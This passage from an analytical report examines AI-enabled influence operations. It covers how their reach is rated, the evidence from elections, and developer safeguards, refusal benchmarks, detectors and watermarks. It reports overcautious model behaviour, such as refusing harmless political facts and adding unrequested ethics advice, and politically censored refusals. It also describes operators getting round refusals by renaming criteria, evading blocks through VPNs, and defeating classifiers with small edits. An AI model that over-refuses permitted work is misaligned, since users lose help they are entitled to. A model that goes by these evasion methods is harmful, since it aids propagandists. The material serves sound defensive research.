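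Some of Storm-1516's stories have spread beyond X. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of them. When a politician repeats a story, it can reach people who would never have seen the original account.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale in 2020, before he joined OpenAI, to compare influence operations using evidence that outsiders can see. Analysts do not have to measure changes in the audience's behaviour, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* explains. The definitions below come from Nimmo's summary in *The Breakout Scale*, and the ratings are those OpenAI and Anthropic gave to 16 operations in 2026.

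| Category | Definition | Rated by OpenAI | Rated by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs" | Kenyan political tweets |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | A campaign against US data centres | LKM's news sites; the Malaysian platform; the MEK's shared agent |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food"; the Burke Institute | Iranian state institutions; the Bangladeshi fake news; "Deadshot" |
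| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | "No Bell"; "Trolling Stone"; "Bogus Bylines" | The radio operation in Bangui |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it | "Dark Clark" | None |
| 6 | It causes a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None | None |

Eleven of the 16 rated 3 or lower, meaning the analysts saw no sign that they had spread beyond social media. "Tech and Tariffs" and the data-centre campaign, both of Chinese origin, are typical. OpenAI found no evidence that the data-centre campaign, which exploited real worries about energy prices, had spread beyond its own activity. The Kenyan operator had Claude write tweets in batches of 50 and make them look like grassroots comments, but Anthropic saw no sign that they had reached real people.

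"No Bell" is an example of a 4. The user, probably in Russia, had ChatGPT write articles and social media posts about African politics, and sometimes pasted in a manager's feedback in Russian. One article proposed Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize, which the user said was meant to annoy Donald Trump's team. The operation's Facebook pages posed as African news outlets but drew few followers. One had about 3,000 before Meta removed it, and three new ones had almost none. But news websites in several African countries, including South Africa's *Sunday Independent*, published articles under the name of Manuel Godsin, the scholar whom OpenAI could not trace. The photograph of "Godsin" also appeared on a Russian legal networking site, where it was said to show a law student in St Petersburg.

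OpenAI put "No Bell" at the low end of category 4 because of those placements. It gave "Trolling Stone" the same rating after regional Argentine outlets published some of its articles, despite its poor results on Facebook. The rating is based on the furthest point any of the material reached, and hardly depends on how many people read it. "Bogus Bylines" also received a 4, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that its articles often attracted few comments or reactions.

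Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has now exposed 30 covert operations and finds that those placing content in real media tend to reach further than those relying on fake accounts. The finding is plausible, but it is partly true by definition if reach is measured on the Breakout Scale, where a placed article scores 4 however few people read it.

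Official responses give better evidence of an effect, because officials rarely deny a rumour that nobody has heard. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, "Dark Clark" released a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. Johnson reports that the government publicly denied it. However, a denial can also spread a rumour.

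Analysts must use judgement to apply the categories, and their ratings are not always consistent. Anthropic gave the Bangladeshi operation a 3 because matching videos appeared on several channels and platforms, though it found no evidence of a wider audience. LKM's network also appeared on several platforms without a visible audience, but it received a 2. The operation in Bangui received a 4 largely because a radio station broadcast its material daily, but investigators at All Eyes on Wagner report that the Wagner Group created and funded that station. The MEK's operation also had its own television and radio channels, but it received only a 2.

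### What the ratings leave out

The scale works best for operations that seek the widest possible audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it works poorly for operations that do not need wide exposure, such as those that use fake personas to slowly build relationships or join a community. The paper proposes also measuring these individual interactions and the influence that comes from information inside AI models.

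Some operations can do harm even if few people see them. When the MEK impersonated an activist, the operators analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. The operator of "Deadshot" wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, where the intended audience was a room of diplomats. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* gives the public side of an operation called "Vague Focus" a low rating of 2, but does not rate its covert approaches to individuals because there was too little evidence to assess them.

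The rated operations are also a biased sample. They all used a hosted model, and their operators were careless or unlucky enough to be caught. The sample excludes groups that run an open-weight model on their own machines, who may be more skilled. On the other hand, developers do not publish every case they find, and may choose the more striking ones. Some ratings are also low because Anthropic stopped several operations, including LKM's, before they could build an audience.

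Both companies are judging the misuse of their own products. Low ratings suggest that the products do little damage, and high ones make the company's investigators look more useful, so the ratings could be biased in either direction. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI wants to build data centres and so was not neutral when it reported on a campaign against them, though OpenAI's report did not blame foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition. Nimmo applies his own scale at OpenAI, which probably helps consistency but doesn't replace an outside check. Neither developer has access to all of the platforms' data on who saw the posts.

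### The elections of 2024 and 2026

Many commentators expected a flood of deepfakes in 2024, when dozens of countries held national elections. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections, collected by *Wired*, and found that half had no deceptive purpose. Some campaigns, for example, used AI to translate a candidate's speech. They thought that, in most of the deceptive cases, someone could have made equally misleading material without AI at modest cost. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related and political misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its apps. That figure covers only what fact-checkers chose to check, and it leaves out any AI content they didn't recognize as such.

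In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), the Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably changed the result of the US presidential election. It attributed the absence of evidence mainly to a lack of data on how voters had behaved, so the finding does not prove that there was no effect. The Institute also thought that AI content had inflamed political debate.

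There is less evidence on the US midterms of November 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations published its article on the Talarico video the day before the vote, so it could describe the video's spread and the chatbots' mistakes but not any effect on the result. To estimate that effect, researchers would need to know which Texans saw the video and how their choices differed from those of similar people who did not. Linvill and Warren's study of stories planted between 2023 and 2025 has only just been published, and a comparable study of the midterms could take as long.

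### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also do harm by making people doubt real evidence. In 2019 the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named one form of this the "liar's dividend". They argued that as the public learns how good fakes are, a politician caught on a genuine recording can more easily dismiss it as fake. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of the crowd at a Harris rally in Detroit was AI-generated, although thousands of people had been there and others had filmed the crowd.

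*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) used five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians can regain support by falsely calling a real scandal fake. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, then read an invented response in which the politician called the story fake, apologised or said nothing. The false denials won back some support, even among supporters of the other party, and worked better than an apology or silence. They worked when participants had read about the scandal, but were largely ineffective when participants had seen it on video.

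That last result is reassuring but may already be out of date. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a realistic AI video of an event that never happened. Suppose that 2 in every 100 convincing recordings of politicians are fake. A viewer with no other information should be 98% sure that a given recording is real. If 30 in every 100 are fake, the viewer should be only 70% sure, and a politician's denial becomes much easier to believe. Loth and colleagues describe an extreme version of this argument, Ferrara's "Generative AI Paradox", in which fakes become so common and so hard to check that people reasonably discount all digital evidence.

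An older experiment supports part of this. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed 2,005 people in the UK versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The deceptive versions left many more people uncertain than deceived, and those who were uncertain trusted news on social media less. But Schiff and colleagues found no fall in general trust in the media after a politician's false denial. There is good evidence that dismissing evidence as fake can help one politician through one scandal, but much less that the public is losing trust in evidence altogether. People seldom judge a recording by itself, since they can also ask who published it and whether anyone else was there.

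### The dispute over magnitude

Simon, Altay and Mercier made the main sceptical argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that there was already far more misinformation online than anyone could read, and that most people saw little of it. The minority who consumed a lot did so because it suited their existing views, not because they could not find anything better. More misinformation would therefore change little. Higher quality would also change little, since crude fakes already satisfied this audience. Simon and Altay reviewed the evidence again after the 2024 elections, in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), and still thought the fears were exaggerated. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly think the problem lies in the demand for misinformation and the ways it spreads.

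Much of the field evidence supports them. Most exposed operations found few readers, and the successful ones depended on newspapers, broadcasters or influencers. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* looks back at the forecasts Goldstein and colleagues made in 2023 under the heading "Managing Expectations".

Others are less willing to conclude from the failures so far that AI-made disinformation is harmless. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that it is still unclear whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns influence public opinion, but stresses that AI can increase both their quantity and quality. Studies of vote choice would also miss some harms, such as a talking point that fills the news for a week or an official who wrongly thinks the public is angry.

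Small effects are also very hard to detect. To have a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference *d* in the share of people voting for a candidate, a simple comparison needs roughly

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

people in each group, where *p* is the candidate's share of the vote. If *p* is 50%, detecting a difference of half a percentage point takes about 160,000 people who saw the disinformation and as many who did not. With 750 in each group, about the size of the study of Russian tweets, the smallest difference that a simple comparison could reliably detect is around seven points. That study used more sensitive methods, but it could still have missed an effect large enough to decide a close election.

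This limits what the sceptics can conclude, but it does not show that the opposite view is right. An effect too small for good studies to detect is far less than the collapse of democratic debate that some commentators predicted, and many other influences on a close election are just as small. The sceptics have the stronger argument so far for articles, posts and videos.

The argument that AI-made disinformation has little effect is weaker for conversation, because it depends on people ignoring most of what propagandists publish. People choose to use chatbots and ask them about politics. In experiments, conversations changed minds more than messages did, and some of the change lasted at least a month. An outside propagandist still has to corrupt a chatbot's answers or draw people into talking to a fake persona, which is hard to do on a large scale, but a company or government that controls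 a popular chatbot already has an audience.

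## Safeguards run by AI developers

A company that hosts a model can set rules for its use, train it to refuse some requests, monitor accounts and close those that break the rules.

### Rules, refusals and filters

A usage policy lists what customers may not do. Anthropic's policy prohibits coordinated inauthentic behaviour and the profiling of activists and journalists. Such a policy gives the company grounds to close an account even if everything the customer generated was lawful and true, but the company needs other means to detect violations. Broad rules also affect honest users. For example, OpenAI restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, which may inconvenience a candidate who only wants help with a leaflet.

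Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. The model has to judge a request from the conversation, so refusal works best when the request reveals its purpose. OpenAI's June 2026 threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes operators who asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li". ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks, but it did extract usernames from text, remove links and format data for spreadsheets for the same operators. These tasks are common in ordinary office work, so a model that refused them would be much less useful.

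Translation and editing raise the same problem, since the user supplies the content and may have an innocent reason for wanting it in another form. A user can also reword a request after the model objects to it. The operator in Bangui had Claude score radio staff partly on their politics. When Claude pointed this out, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and continued.

Refusals sometimes hinder research. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that several models declined to give percentages for the 2024 US presidential candidates. Claude 3 Haiku refused for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. The researchers suspected that developers had deliberately prevented election predictions, and noted that excluding the models that refused could bias their results.

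A classifier is a separate program that scores each request or answer and blocks or flags the suspicious ones. Developers can update it without retraining the model, but it has to find a few harmful requests among many legitimate ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an influence operation, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million requests, it would flag 90 from operations and about 10,000 from other users. If it blocked everything it flagged, more than 99% of the blocked requests would be legitimate.

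### Judging the account

Developers can reduce this problem by looking at an account's whole history. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to an operation, and that certain habits, such as asking for the same comment in 20 voices, are three times as common among operators as among other users. If an account shows *k* of these habits and they are independent of each other, then

odds that it belongs to an operation = (1 / 9,999) × 3ᵏ

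One habit raises the odds to only about 3 in 10,000, but ten raise them to about six to one. These numbers are invented, and real habits tend to occur together, which weakens the evidence. According to Anthropic, the Kenyan operator who had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50 used the same template to advertise shops. An ordinary marketing agency's account could therefore look very similar, and a person would need to read some of the content to distinguish them.

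Investigators can also use evidence from outside the text. In its threat reports, OpenAI mentions the language of the prompts, working hours and the use of VPNs, which hide a user's location. Each is weak evidence alone; many people use VPNs for privacy, for example. This kind of investigation reduces honest users' privacy, because company staff may read conversations that users thought were private. Journalists and opposition activists have particular reason to worry, as their work can resemble the activity investigators look for.

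Closing accounts does little to deter an operator who can open new ones. The operator in Gaibandha rotated through 29 accounts. After removing them, Anthropic built detectors for the operation's characteristic behaviour because it expected the operator to return. Operators can also evade country-wide blocks. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, and OpenAI does not allow access from China, but state-linked operators in both countries used VPNs. The blocks probably do more to exclude ordinary people who would have used the models harmlessly than to stop these operators.

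### The "cyber special operations" case

In mid-October 2025, the ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised the treatment of people in Inner Mongolia. According to OpenAI, the six-part plan included sending Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents and stirring up anger about US tariffs. ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan.

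At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on the campaign. The report covered five of the six parts, all except Inner Mongolia, and named a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found the hashtag in small numbers on X, Pixiv and Blogspot, next to memes attacking Takaichi that did not appear to have been made with OpenAI's models. The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most. The campaign then failed to find an audience, for reasons unrelated to the refusal.

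The user also asked for edits to other progress reports, which described a wider programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party, with 300 operators in the user's province alone and similar teams elsewhere. The reports listed more than 100 tactics. In one case, operators reportedly posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident that their public statements had broken the law. In another, they forged documents from a US county court to try to get a social media platform to remove content.

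OpenAI could check some of these claims. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for a living dissident, Jie Lijian, and Voice of America had reported in 2023 that such images were circulating. The user also mentioned a website whose name matched one that OpenAI had already linked to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation. OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove other claims, because they concerned offline events or because checking them required data that only the platforms hold.

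Officials who write progress reports have reasons to exaggerate, but they are unlikely to have invented an unflattering figure in one of the reports. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 (under 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments.

The case shows a conflict between refusing requests and investigating the user. If ChatGPT had refused to edit anything about the programme, the user might have gone elsewhere and OpenAI would have learned much less. But by editing the reports, ChatGPT helped an organisation that harasses dissidents with its paperwork. That help is easier to defend than advice on the Takaichi plan would have been, because the reports described work already done, while the advice could have made a future attack more effective.

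### What developers and platforms can each see

A developer may see a campaign being planned but, as Anthropic points out, can no longer see it once it goes live. Social networks usually first see the campaign at that point. In the Takaichi case, OpenAI had the plan and the progress report, while the platforms could see how the accounts logged in, which other accounts they were connected to, and what they had posted before their removal.

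Each side can therefore give the other a starting point for an investigation. OpenAI began investigating "No Bell", the Russian operation that placed articles in African media, after a lead from Meta. Anthropic found the operator in Bangui after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, the investigators who had reported on the radio station. Anthropic also found the Kenyan operator after OpenAI warned it about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's service. Without that warning, a ban by one developer might have just moved the work to another.

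Companies usually share indicators, such as web domains, account names and technical identifiers. Anthropic, for example, published an identifier that connected all the sites in LKM's network of fake newsrooms to one hosting account. Platforms can use these indicators regardless of which model wrote the articles. Sharing also spreads mistakes, because if one company wrongly identifies a marketing agency as an influence operation, others may ban the agency too.

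OpenAI and Anthropic also publish threat reports, which help outside researchers and warn people who may be targets of an operation. However, the reports do not show how many accounts the investigators closed by mistake.

### An independent test of refusals

Outsiders can test refusals much more easily than account monitoring, because testing refusals requires only access to the model. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from eight developers on claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. Its system collects about a million articles and posts a week, extracts claims that would do harm if many people believed them, and selects 50. The researchers score only claims that an automated fact-check has not found to be true, which include misleading and unverifiable claims as well as false ones.

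Each model receives four differently worded requests to turn a claim into a social media post. The simplest just asks for a post, while the most manipulative casts the model as a news influencer or campaigner. None mentions disinformation or the origin of the claim. Another model judges whether the answer strengthened the claim, repeated it or removed most of the harm. The first two count as compliance. The judge agreed with human reviewers about compliance in 92.3% of the cases they checked.

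As a control, Quelle and colleagues tried 50 harmless political facts, such as Finland and Sweden joining NATO, and 50 well-founded statements critical of China. The table gives compliance rates for some of the models in July 2026.

| Model | State-backed claims | Harmless political facts | Criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13% | 70% | 83% |
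| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 63% | 98% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai) | 76% | 99% | 92% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Compliance depended much more on the developer than on the size of the model. The three Mistral models each complied at least 88% of the time, and in over 60% of their answers they made the claim more harmful, for example by inventing details. Newer models were not always stricter. Claude Opus 5 complied with 13% of the requests, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, complied with about 3%.

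Anthropic's models had low rates, but they also failed to write up 28% to 30% of the harmless facts as asked. Not all of these failures were refusals. Haiku often added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the judge counted as weakening the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but removed most of the harm from 35% of them. An altered post is more useful to an honest user than a refusal, but a user who doesn't notice the change may publish something they didn't mean.

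Some refusals shielded a government from criticism. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the requests about harmless facts but only 18% of those critical of China. For Kimi K3, a filter outside the model caused part of the effect by blocking 55 of the 200 requests critical of China. A low score on state-backed claims can therefore reflect censorship as well as caution about propaganda.

Models complied most with the plainest request, so operators may not need elaborate disguises. But the tests were all in English, and refusals may be weaker in other languages. More importantly, the benchmark measures only a model's response to a single request, so it does not show whether OpenAI or Google would notice an account that made a thousand such requests. None of the published evaluations discussed here is a comparable independent test of monitoring or bans.

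### Moving to open-weight models

The main objection to all these safeguards is that an operator can avoid them by downloading an open-weight model. In the "cyber special operations" case, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. Olejnik reports that the IO Factory simulation worked with several open-weight models, including Qwen3.6 and GLM-5.2, so such models can fill every role, at least in a simulated campaign.

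In Musser's cost model, an operator prefers the hosted model as long as

P × λ < c × (p₁ − p₂) / p₂

Here *P* is the cost of being caught once, λ is the chance that a draft leads to detection, *c* is the cost of producing and checking a draft, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of drafts from the hosted and open models that are usable. For *P*, Musser counted only the cost of the time needed to get back into the service, which averaged $6.84. His other averages give a *c* of about $0.10. If the open model is 90% as good, the right-hand side is about $0.011, which is why the operator would switch at a detection rate of only about 0.2%.

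Once an operator has switched to another model, better monitoring of the first makes no difference. If the second model is 90% as good, each usable post costs only about 11% more (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11), which is the most that monitoring can add to the cost of content. Monitoring adds nothing to the cost if the two models are equally good.

The relevant gap between open and commercial models is in how usable their drafts are for a particular task, not in general ability. *Sword and Shield* (2025) found an uncensored open model clearly weaker than commercial ones and argued that malicious actors often have to make do with such models. But it compared that model with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5, which are all now old. The best open models are now less than a year behind the best closed ones, so Musser's conclusion is probably even more accurate for posts and simple articles than it was in 2023.

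Open models may be poorer substitutes for hosted ones in complicated work. The operators of the Malaysian platform used Claude to build software for profiling voters and managing accounts, and a weaker model might fail at this much more often. If a hosted model succeeded 60% of the time and an open one 30%, switching would double the cost of each completed task. However, none of the influence operations in Anthropic's September report used the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. They used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so open models need only match those to be adequate substitutes.

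### Why operators stay

Many operators still use hosted models. The Chinese operators who campaigned against American data centres wrote their posts with ChatGPT although they could have used Chinese models for free, and OpenAI could not establish why.

Convenience is one likely reason propagandists stay with hosted models. Musser warned that they may settle for whatever is easiest, even if it costs more in the long run. Small campaigns may also have a financial reason to stay. In one of his examples, an operator could spend $600 adapting an open model to match a hosted one that detected one draft in 1,000. This paid off only above about 130,000 drafts, with a 95% interval from 38,000 to 420,000. Ready-made open models have improved since then, so the break-even point is probably lower now.

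Musser's $6.84 is far too low, because an operator whom a developer exposes may lose fake accounts, websites and a paying client as well as access to the model. In his formula, however, a higher *P* only gives the operator a reason to leave sooner, and the extra cost of content remains 11%. Exposure is therefore expensive mainly for operators who do not expect it.

Many operators still seem to use developers' hosted models carelessly. OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024, yet in 2026 it and Anthropic were still finding state-linked users who described their employers and plans in conversation. Refusals and bans may also deter people who would give up rather than learn to run their own model. But developers cannot count the operators who have already left, and each report shows the remaining operators what gave others away. Developers may therefore find fewer operations in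 future even if the total number does not fall.

The information AI developers collect can still be useful after an operator switches to another model, because the switch does not change the operation's old domains, its fake accounts or its habit of using a particular hashtag. This is a better argument for investigating accounts than the claim that bans make propaganda expensive.

### Persuasion in safety frameworks

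Usage policies cover what customers do with a model. The largest developers also have safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. An early version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.

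The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it now tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to reverse. It moved persuasion out of the framework and now addresses it through its Model Spec (the rules for how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

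The change matters because a model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked area must have adequate safeguards before release, and the framework no longer sets this condition for persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted that society also has to respond to persuasive AI but argued that this does not excuse OpenAI from tracking it. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

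Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the abilities its Frontier Safety Framework tracks. Its Gemini 3.6 Flash still complied more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the InfoOps Bench test. This does not contradict Google DeepMind's stricter treatment of persuasion, because the benchmark tests whether a model will write a post, while the framework concerns how well it can manipulate people. Anthropic deals with influence operations through its usage policy and its threat investigators, much as OpenAI does.

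OpenAI's decision is reasonable for posts and articles, since larger models have made them little more persuasive. It is harder to defend for conversation, where extra training can make a chatbot much more persuasive and a developer could measure the change before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained on X that the new framework had also dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which have had this kind of extra training. Account investigators look for customers who misuse a model, so they are poorly placed to notice if the developer itself has made the model more manipulative.

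## Detecting and marking AI-generated content

A developer's safeguards work only inside its own service. A platform or fact-checker who finds a suspicious post cannot see the account that requested it, and often has only the post to examine. To find out whether a model produced it, they can run a classifier, software that looks for traces of a generator. Developers can make AI-generated content easier to identify by hiding a watermark in their models' output or by attaching a signed record to each file.

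### What classifiers learn

Engineers build a classifier by training a model to separate human examples from synthetic ones. Some text classifiers measure how predictable the words are. GLTR, for instance, runs a text through a language model and counts how many tokens were among the model's top 10, 100 or 1,000 predictions. Generated text usually contains more of the top predictions, and Grover's output was detectable for the same reason. Other classifiers are language models retrained to classify text directly, so it is hard to know which features they rely on. A classifier called FAST also tracks the people and places in an article, because generators of its time often mentioned them inconsistently across sentences.

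Pu, Sarwar and colleagues (*Deepfake Text Detection*, 2022) tested six classifiers on text from outside the laboratory. They generated 1,000 articles with each of three paid services aimed at search-engine marketers, and collected 887 comments by a GPT-3 bot that Reddit users had talked to for a week before learning it was a bot. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of synthetic texts that a classifier catches with the share of the texts it flags that are synthetic.

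| Classifier | Trained on | F1 on its own test set | F1 on text collected online |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR, using GPT-2 | General web text | 98.5% | 1.0% to 61.5% |
| BERT-Defense | General web text | 88.8% | 14.1% to 65.9% |
| GLTR, using BERT | General web text | 79.6% | 41.4% to 85.6% |
| Grover | News | 87.1% | 76.9% to 87.6% |
| FAST | News | 87.0% | 88.5% to 94.9% |
| RoBERTa-Defense | News | 86.3% | 87.4% to 92.1% |

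The version of GLTR with the best laboratory score missed almost all the generated text from two of the services. The classifiers trained on news still performed well, but Pu and colleagues tested them only on news, which is easier to classify than social network content. A high published score is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier will do on unfamiliar material.

Retraining BERT-Defense on just ten synthetic and ten human comments from Reddit improved it from 14% to 72%, and using 100 of each brought it to 95%. It needed far fewer samples than the detectors Zellers and colleagues tested, probably because it had already been trained on 10,000 other synthetic texts. A platform that has caught part of a campaign may therefore be able to find the rest, at least until the operator changes something. Pu and colleagues found that small, easy changes by attackers defeated many of the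 classifiers.

All six predate ChatGPT, but newer classifiers have much the same weakness. In their 2026 review, Zhang and colleagues report that trained text classifiers can drop below 60% on generators they have not seen. They also cite a fall in AUC from 0.946 in English to 0.537 in German. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random synthetic text above a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5. Such a drop would be a serious handicap against a network like LKM's, which published in about 20 languages. Texts that a person and a model had written together caused the most false alarms, and such texts are now very common.

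Commercial products also look for habits of phrasing. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions frequent use of the word "quietly" as a habit that detection companies could pick up. Operators can easily notice these habits too, and some have already asked Claude to remove them.

### Pictures, sound and video

An image classifier learns to detect fakes from patterns in the pixels, and these patterns differ between families of generators. Zhang and colleagues cite a classifier, trained on an older type of generator, that scored 3% on images from diffusion models, now the most common type. They call this nearly random, but guessing would normally score about 50%, so the classifier presumably mistook almost every fake for a photograph.

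A newer detection method has a diffusion model try to reproduce the image, because such models reproduce generated images more closely than photographs. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% to about 51% after the images went through ordinary JPEG compression. Social networks compress most of what users upload, so a platform would face this problem routinely.

Audio classifiers analyse the frequencies and rhythm of a voice. Compression interferes here too, because it leaves its own traces in the recording. Researchers built many video classifiers to detect face swaps, and these are no help with clips that a model has generated from scratch. According to Zhang and colleagues, the AUC of leading detectors is 45% to 50% lower on material from the internet than in laboratory tests, so a detector that scored 0.95 in the laboratory would perform close to chance.

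Zhang and colleagues took these figures from separate studies, some several years old, and the best current detectors may do better. But generators also change, and detector makers can respond to a new generator only after it appears.

### How many flags are right

As with a developer's filters, most of a good detector's flags can be wrong if synthetic posts are rare. Let *b* be the share of posts that are synthetic, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of human posts that it flags by mistake. Then

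share of flags that are right = s × b ÷ [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

The table applies this to a million posts and a detector that catches 90% of synthetic posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

| Synthetic posts | Synthetic posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180,000 | 8,000 | 96% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

In the last row, a team checking 500 flags a day would find about 41 synthetic posts and 459 written by people. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 human posts, rather than one in 100.

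In the first row, nearly every flag is right, but the flags are less useful for finding propaganda. If a fifth of all posts are synthetic, most of them probably come from people who wanted help with their spelling or a funny picture. Wei and colleagues want researchers to measure the risk that remains across a whole system when the budget for checking is limited, instead of accuracy on fixed test sets. That seems right, since a platform has to decide what to do with each flag and has a limited number of reviewers.

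### A watermark made of word choices

With a watermark, the defender tests for a signal that the developer deliberately put there, and can set a very low rate of false alarms in advance. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme for text that needs no retraining of the model. Each time the model is about to produce a token, the software does the following:

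1. It turns the previous token into a number, using a fixed function.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The split looks random, but anyone who knows the function can repeat it.
3. It raises the scores of the green tokens a little.
4. It draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

A stricter version of the software forbids red tokens. That makes the watermark very easy to detect, but the model can no longer write "Barack Obama" if "Obama" is red after "Barack". The gentler version multiplies the weight of each green token by e^δ, where δ sets the strength. With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4. If "big" (green) and "large" (red) start out equally likely, the chance of "big" rises from 50% to 88%. If "Obama" is red but starts with a 99% chance, it still has a 93% chance. The signal therefore builds up mainly where the model has several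 likely words to choose from.

To test a text, the defender recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. This does not require access to the model. If the text has *T* tokens, *G* of them are green and the green list takes up a share γ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest calling a text watermarked if *z* is above 4. In theory, about three in 100,000 human texts would exceed that threshold.

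The next table assumes γ = 0.5 and treats each word as one token.

| Share of green words | 25 words | 50 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.2 | 8.5 |

If 65% of its words are green, a 200-word text passes the threshold, but a 50-word text falls well short. A platform could lower the threshold to 2.1 to catch the shorter text, but it would then wrongly flag about 17,000 of every million human posts instead of about 30.

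The share of green tokens depends on the strength of the watermark and on the subject. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 500 news-like texts of 200 tokens each, with the watermark strength δ set to 2. On average, almost 80% of the tokens were green, and the test detected 98.4% of the texts. Most of the misses were predictable passages, such as text that the model had memorised. The test detected all of the texts in the three quarters with the most freedom in word choice.

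The *z* test gives somewhat more false alarms in practice than its formula predicts, as *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns. One reason is that a pair of words always gets the same colour, so a human text that keeps repeating one green pair can look watermarked. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. Anyone who plans to use such a test to accuse people should first try it on a large collection of human writing.

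Short posts are less of a problem if an investigator can test them as a group, which requires other evidence, such as shared infrastructure, that already connects the accounts. Twenty posts of 50 words contain 1,000 words, and at 65% green they would together give a *z* of about 9.5. This would show that the group was using the model, but not which posts were machine-written.

### SynthID and what a mark proves

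Google DeepMind published another watermarking scheme, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024, and Anthropic now uses a version of it for Claude. It chooses each token through a kind of tournament among possible next tokens, and a secret key and the few preceding tokens determine the winner. The choice is still effectively random to a reader, and Anthropic describes the method as changing only where the randomness comes from. To check for loss of quality, Google watermarked some of its Gemini chatbot's responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

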